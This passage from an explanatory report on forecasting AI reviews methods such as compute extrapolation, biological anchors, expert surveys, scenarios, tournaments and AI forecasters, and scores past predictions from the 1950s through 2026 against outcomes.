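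Disagreement about the present rate matters far more. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency include threefold and twentyfold a year, which compound over ten years to totals more than eight orders of magnitude apart. Yet with K at 0.3 and ten years of data, the formula would give a range of only about 2 to 4.6 around a measured rate of threefold a year. It accounts for the noise in one series of measurements, but not for the possibility that the series measures the wrong thing.

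Researchers sometimes replace a test with a harder version and then have to join the two sets of results. Costa compared six models on the MMLU knowledge test and its successor, MMLU-Pro. Differences between models were about the same size on both tests when measured on one mathematical scale, but twice as large on MMLU-Pro when measured on another. Researchers would need about 23 models scored on both tests to reliably detect a distortion as small as 10%.

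Governments or companies may also decide to slow down. At tenfold growth a year, a two-year pause would leave effective compute a hundred times lower than the trend implies. Forecasters can't estimate the probability of such a decision from past growth alone, and their forecasts can influence it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, give the example of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies adopted it as a shared schedule, which helped to make it true. A forecast of dangerously fast growth could have the opposite effect if it persuaded companies to accept limits like those OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed.

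### Comparing compute with a requirement

A trend in compute doesn't show when AI will be able to do any particular thing. To get a date, some forecasters estimate how much compute a milestone would take and when companies could afford it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain as a reference point.

In outline, the forecaster first estimates how many operations a second the brain performs, and then how much compute it would take to train an artificial network of similar power. The forecaster then projects budgets, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to predict the year when the effective compute available for one training run will reach that requirement. Because the requirement is so uncertain, Cotra gave it a wide probability distribution, which produces a distribution of dates.

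Here is a simplified version with illustrative numbers. Grok 4's training run in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose human-level AI would take 10^32 with the algorithms of 2025, and effective training compute grows tenfold a year. Effective compute would then reach the requirement in late 2030. If the requirement is 10^35, that happens three years later. If effective compute grows only threefold a year, the two dates become 2036 and late 2042.

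Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological estimates could shift Cotra's dates by decades. The central assumption, that enough compute produces a human-level mind, is also unproven. According to Sarma and colleagues, no one has systematically reproduced the influential compute models or tried to find where they fail, as researchers do with climate models. Language models drafted most of the Sarma review and people checked it, so its summaries of other work deserve some care. But its complaint about the lack of testing is easy to believe, because only a handful of people build such models.

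### Base rates from other technologies

Farmer and Lafond used the errors for 53 technologies as a base rate to judge the likely error for one. Forecasters also use base rates to predict how long a technology will take to spread. They choose similar cases, find out how long each took, and start from the average. This guards against treating every new invention as unique.

But the forecast depends on which group the forecaster chooses. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after companies began to adopt it. They also mention ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. If AI spreads through companies like electric motors, most of its effects lie beyond a ten-year forecast, but if it spreads like a popular app, it will take little time. Companies must reorganise their work to benefit from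 AI, as they did with electricity, but they don't need to wait for new machines, just as people don't for an app.

### Expert surveys

In surveys, AI researchers estimate when a milestone will arrive, or how likely it is to arrive by a given year, and the published result is usually the median answer. Researchers know the technical obstacles, but few have any record as forecasters, and people who expect fast progress may be more likely to work in the field.

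The answers also depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may be real, since companies could take a long time to replace workers even after machines could do everything. But it's hard to see why that would take most of a century if machines were better at every task, including planning the change. Framing the question differently can also move the median by ten to fifteen years, even for the same milestone.

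Most respondents probably have no settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of. They may think of recent progress on tests if they picture a list of tasks, or of surgeons and plumbers if they picture whole occupations.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known one about AI. It moves forward in short steps, working out at each one what companies, governments and AI systems would do next. This method can show connections that a trend line leaves out, such as a government reacting to a new model.

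Detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using scenarios to prepare, as military planners do for wars they may think improbable. A scenario can help with this even if its dates are wrong.

### Tournaments and scores

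Forecasting tournaments ask many people the same precise questions and score their answers. Organisers usually combine the answers, for example by taking the median, so that individual mistakes partly cancel out. People with the best records in earlier tournaments are called superforecasters.

A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

$$S = (p - o)^2$$

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

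$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first part is due to chance, and nobody can avoid it. The second is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 on one set of questions in October 2025, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better, and these are equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of about 72% and 68%, respectively.

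Forecasting scores are informative only over many questions. To check a person's calibration, an organiser collects all their 70% forecasts and sees whether about 70% of the events happened. Whether AGI arrives by 2036 is a single question, so the outcome can't show whether 30% or 70% was the better forecast.

A vague forecast cannot be scored, because nobody can say whether o is 0 or 1. Altman's claim about intellectual capacity and Musk's about all of humanity collectively both have this problem. To make a question about AGI scorable, organisers replace the broad idea with specific tests. These are usually easier to pass, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the predicted dates earlier. Long-range questions on prediction markets tie up bettors' money for years, so few people trade and one rich participant can move the price.

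Forecasts made with different methods have moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as fairly strong evidence. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives. An expert answering a survey and a trader in a prediction market may both be reacting to the same METR chart, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

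### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster typically collects recent news on a question, passes it to one or more language models and combines their answers into a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives its own bots standard instructions to consider the time left and the outcome if nothing changes, then describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means they did equally well. The bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points per question in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A straight line through those results would have put them about 30 points behind in the early 2026 contest, but they trailed by 1.25. In February 2026, while that contest was running, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would pass the professionals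 only by mid-2027.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. The four best individual forecasters were still people. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Other contests suggest that AI has roughly caught up. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However,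 the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Speed is a large part of the advantage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. It adds that these systems sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

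Some of the AI systems' success may come from other people's forecasts. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the current price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that stays close to a good market price will look skilled, but most questions about AI in 2036 have no busy market to copy.

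AI models also did badly when asked to forecast scientific progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances and tested six models on advances that came after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a specific result would be achieved, models were right only about half the time, less than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no".

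The models also dated the advances too late, by nine and a half months on average for GPT-5.4. Part of this lateness arises because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a model gets no credit for correctly expecting other advances to be delayed. The questions were also unusually narrow. Some were about a single effect of a drug in mice, which a human expert might not have foreseen either.

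### Why short questions say little about ten years

All the questions in Metaculus's spring contest had answers within a few months. Forecasters had to predict, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by 15 March. Expecting little change is usually sensible for such questions, and Metaculus reminds its bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

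That advice is ambiguous over ten years. "No change" could mean that effective compute stays at its present level, a growth factor of one, or that it keeps growing tenfold a year, a factor of ten billion. Forecasters can't learn which to expect by practicing on quarterly car deliveries.

Skilled forecasters can predict further ahead than ordinary ones. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. But ten years is about twelve times as long as 300 days. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament on threats to human survival in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate, and nobody can yet say which group was more accurate.

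Developers of AI forecasting systems may be able to test them without waiting for events to unfold, by giving a system only the information available at some past date and scoring its answers immediately. To test ten-year forecasts this way, they would need a capable model trained on no text written after 2016. All the questions would also cover the same decade, so a single surprise, such as the success of language models, could make hundreds of answers wrong.

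## How did forecasts made before 2020 turn out?

Only forecasts made at least about ten years ago can show how well people predict AI a decade ahead. AI's founders expected much faster progress than occurred. Forecasts of computing power were much more accurate. In 2016, several hundred researchers predicted when AI would reach a list of specific achievements. Their predictions were fairly accurate overall, but their dates for mathematics were decades too late.

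### The first AI researchers

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow founder of AI research. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its main claim, that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". That phrase is too vague to score, but Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics admired. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

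Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years", of "any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. No machine came close by 1980 or 1985, and none can do all human work today. Muehlhauser notes that Simon still expected people to have jobs where their advantage over machines was greatest. Simon's examples were manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service. This list has proved much more accurate than the date, but the technical claim was still wrong because it covered any work at all.

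I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, revised his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. In a famous 1965 article he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist within the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. All four forecasts failed, and his central date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

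Some early quotations overstate what the researchers believed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

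The founders' optimism was not typical of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that, which proved correct. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reports in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that people who volunteer predictions publicly tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

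Some contemporaries also saw what was missing. Muehlhauser judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about why the methods of the time would fail. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, but Shannon didn't say when such a computer would work.

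### Forecasts of hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power a robot would need to match a person. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimate for the brain rose from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. He then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to predict when such a machine would be affordable.

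In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech reached the first target in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The second also came early. In 2025, $1,000 bought about 7 × 10^13 operations per second, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $37,000 for an Nvidia B200. This figure covers only the chip, and only the simple arithmetic that AI uses, but it is seven times Moravec's target.

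Moravec raised the target to 10^14 in the late 1990s. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s. Grace (2015) found that a billion operations per second cost about $3 in 2015, while Moravec's 1997 chart had implied about $1. The forecast was off by a factor of three after eighteen years, which is a small error for a technology that had improved by several orders of magnitude.

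The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that computing power had recently been doubling in as little as twelve months, which would mean a thousandfold increase in ten years. The fastest supercomputer of late 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The fastest of late 2007 was about 320 times as fast, and the thousandfold increase came in 2009. The twelve-month doubling time therefore gave a ten-year figure about three times too high. An error of that size is about what Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts. With ten years of data and the noise they measured for transistor costs, it gives a standard deviation of a factor of 2.8 at ten years.

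Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made a much less accurate forecast from similar data. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second, his estimate of the brain's computing capacity.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $10 million | before 2010 | 2004, for $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 | 2030 | before 2025 |
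| Moravec, 1990s: 10^14 for $1,000 | about 2030 | likely by about 2027 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 1,000 times faster | 2007 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 | about 2020 | about 150 times too little in 2025 |

If performance per dollar improves 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, hardware will reach Kurzweil's target 12 to 19 years after 2025. He assumed the growth rate would keep rising, but it fell. So hardware forecasts did well when forecasters extended a steady trend and badly when they assumed an accelerating one.

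### Who grades the forecaster

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his other predictions and judged 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They found fewer than half true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

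The grades differ mainly because the predictions are vague. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that by 2009 people would commonly have computers in their clothes and jewellery. Such products existed by then but weren't common, so the grade depends on how strictly the grader reads "commonly". Kurzweil also counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was only a few years late. That's reasonable for judging whether he foresaw the direction of technology, but it makes his own score useless for judging his dates.

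### From hardware to ability

Several forecasters used hardware trends to predict when human-level or superhuman AI would arrive. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted, largely from the trend in hardware, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

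Vinge's forecast will be hard to score even then, because he allowed for four routes to superhuman intelligence. They include computer networks that "wake up" and people so closely linked to computers that others might consider them superhuman. A mathematician who works with the best AI of 2026 might already count as superhuman in that last sense.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is more precise. He expects that by then a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. Alan Turing expected machines to fool about 30% of judges for five minutes by 2000. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a five-minute test, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early. Kurzweil has bet on a much longer and harder interview, so his forecast remains open.

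Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of the universal measure of intelligence, told an interviewer in 2011 that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, unlike Good, who had moved his predicted date later as it approached.

These dates look far more sensible than those of Simon or Good, but they are also later, so there has been less time to prove them wrong. People remember Legg and Kurzweil partly because 2028 and 2029 look plausible in 2026. Their shared method of comparing computers with the brain is also weak. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

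Moravec's record shows that a correct hardware forecast is little help in predicting what machines will be able to do. He expected that by 2010, robots the size of people, with minds like a lizard's, would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Computers had reached his 1980s estimate of the human brain's computing power by 2004, but the robots he expected had not arrived by 2010.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

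Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). They concluded that experts were no better than non-experts. They found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 22% of the predictions they could check gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

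Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each forecaster reached a date, such as by expert intuition or with a model. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was an error.

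When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of researchers working specifically on AGI had chosen a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. The groups are small, but AGI researchers do seem to favour such dates, though this isn't necessarily a bias. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds only weak evidence that forecasters favour dates about 20 years away, and little sign that bias is the reason.

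Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions resembled 15 that had already failed, and so probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that short forecasts make up a larger share of failed predictions than of all predictions, because longer ones have had less time to fail. For example, a 1995 forecast that AI would take ten years had failed by 2012, but a forecast of thirty years had not.

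The data also come from a narrow group. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, 65 predictions remained. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, one circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews.

### The 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 specific milestones, each with a written description. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses, from 21% of the people contacted. The table gives the year by which the researchers thought each milestone had an even chance of being feasible.

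| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2019 | not by early 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | on time |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2022 | not by early 2023 |
| Beat the best people at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | not by early 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | by early 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | by early 2023 |
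| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | by early 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Do publishable mathematical research | 2059 | largely by 2026 |

Levermore (2023) judged all 32 milestones in February 2023 and found that AI had reached ten, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have received for giving every milestone a 50% chance. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

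Nine and ten are close, but the forecasts were wrong in both directions. The researchers had given eight milestones at least an even chance of being reached by then, and AI had reached only four of them. It had also reached six of the 24 they thought less likely. Milestones in writing and programming came earlier than forecast, while those in games and robotics came later. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the Brier score to 0.31, so the researchers did know something about which tasks were harder.

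Levermore's judgments are partly subjective. He also used only one of the survey's two ways of asking, and the two produced different forecasts. People asked when AI would be able to write a top-forty song gave a median of ten years, while those asked for the chance that it could do so within ten years said 27.5%.

The largest known errors were in mathematics. The researchers expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. In November 2025, about 25 years earlier than forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

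The milestone for research was stricter. AI had to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals, and also come up with the theorems. The median forecast was that this would take 43 years. OpenAI's results on open problems show that AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Armstrong and Sotala observed in 2012 that mathematicians seldom forecast when major problems will be solved, because insight is hard to predict.

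However, people had posed those problems, so the results don't fully meet the milestone. According to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), reports that AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems seemed at first to show that it could get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but the case turned out to be more ambiguous. Even if AI needs several more years to choose good theorems by itself, the forecast of 2059 will have been far too late.

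The researchers were equally cautious about their own jobs. They expected it to be 80 to 124 years before AI could do an AI researcher's work, depending on where they had studied. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research under supervision a decade later, which is hard to reconcile with a date in the 2090s or beyond.

It is too early to score these surveys' forecasts of human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050. The corresponding date was 2061 in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Forecasts in the 2016 survey varied widely with where researchers had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected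 human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

### Long-range forecasts outside AI

*Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. Very few included a test, a date and a probability, which are all needed to calculate a Brier score. The 2016 survey is unusual because it included all three for 32 milestones. Researchers gave 20 of them an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

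Other fields have the same problem. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) found that most old forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to judge or gave no probabilities, so we know little about how well people could do if they tried hard to be precise. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

The few direct tests give mixed results. In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as likely by 2000. Expert judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the higher rate to the steady trends behind those two fields, which also helped Moravec's forecasts.

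Experts on politics have done worse. In Philip Tetlock's long-term study, published in 2005 and cited by Grace and colleagues, they predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did. Tetlock and colleagues reported a longer test in 2023, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Building a bomb takes years of visible work, whereas a border can move after a sudden political collapse. Chip factories and data centres also take years of visible work to build, so forecasters have more evidence about future computing power than about the next new method.

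## How have forecasts made since 2020 turned out?

Since 2020, forecasters have made many numerical predictions about AI, with deadlines usually one to three years away. They have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, especially in mathematics, and the revenue of AI companies. They have overestimated how quickly the public and governments would react, and some company leaders have predicted dates for superhuman AI that were too early.

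### A contest on mathematics problems

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the results for June 2022. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. They expected 57% on the MMLU knowledge test, and the actual score was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tests whether a model still recognises pictures altered to fool it.

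On the S-shaped curve behind Ho and colleagues' capability index, the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% is almost four times as large as the forecasters expected. But whether their forecast was too low or too high depended on luck. The 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

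Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were bad. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, which probably made some of them look overconfident. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. The group gave AI only about a one in four chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022.

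Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the outcomes. The MATH score of 69.6% was slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above the median forecast for that benchmark. Metaculus forecasters did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median was too low, because combining two existing methods should already beat it.

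### Superforecasters and AI experts

The 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, in which the two groups could not agree about AI, also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

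| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised. Some superforecasters had apparently not followed the news. According to Steinhardt, their first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, even though Minerva had just reached 50%. An AI model passed 55% within a year.

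Across all subjects, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. Experts on climate technology were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. People who work on a technology may simply expect faster progress than others do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow.

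Neither the typical participant nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the results can't settle the disagreement about AI that the tournament left open.

### One-year surveys

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

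| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
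| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of timing. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and while it was still open OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already beaten the median that earlier respondents gave for the end of 2025. People who answered later could base their forecasts on the new score.

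The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion even from that level, but it grew 4.8-fold.

The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but they clearly underestimated how much models could help beginners with biology.

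People who expected superhuman machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report used the brain as a reference point, came third, but according to Planned Obsolescence she was still somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### The expert panel and the surprise in mathematics

Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel, LEAP. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and about 60 superforecasters. AI has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts.

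*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of these forecasts with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, a panelist who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had expected AI to score 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems only by 2030.

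Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also measured progress in percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a very low score that has just doubled may soon rise steeply.

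The largest error concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in December 2024 when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered a similar question between August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven.

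The experts considered a solution by 2040 more likely than not, so their 60% wasn't wrong, but few of them can have expected an AI company to publish one about a year later. Todd had assumed a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

### Did METR's trend line predict 2026?

When METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR's main trend, a doubling every seven months, would have brought that to about four hours by April 2026. METR also noted a faster trend in the most recent data, a doubling about every four months, which would have brought it to about 11 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours that month, with a 95% range from 8.5 to 55.1. The main trend was therefore too slow, while the faster one was compatible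 with this measurement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, fell between the two trends at 5.7 hours.

Most forecasters also expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon for 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March.

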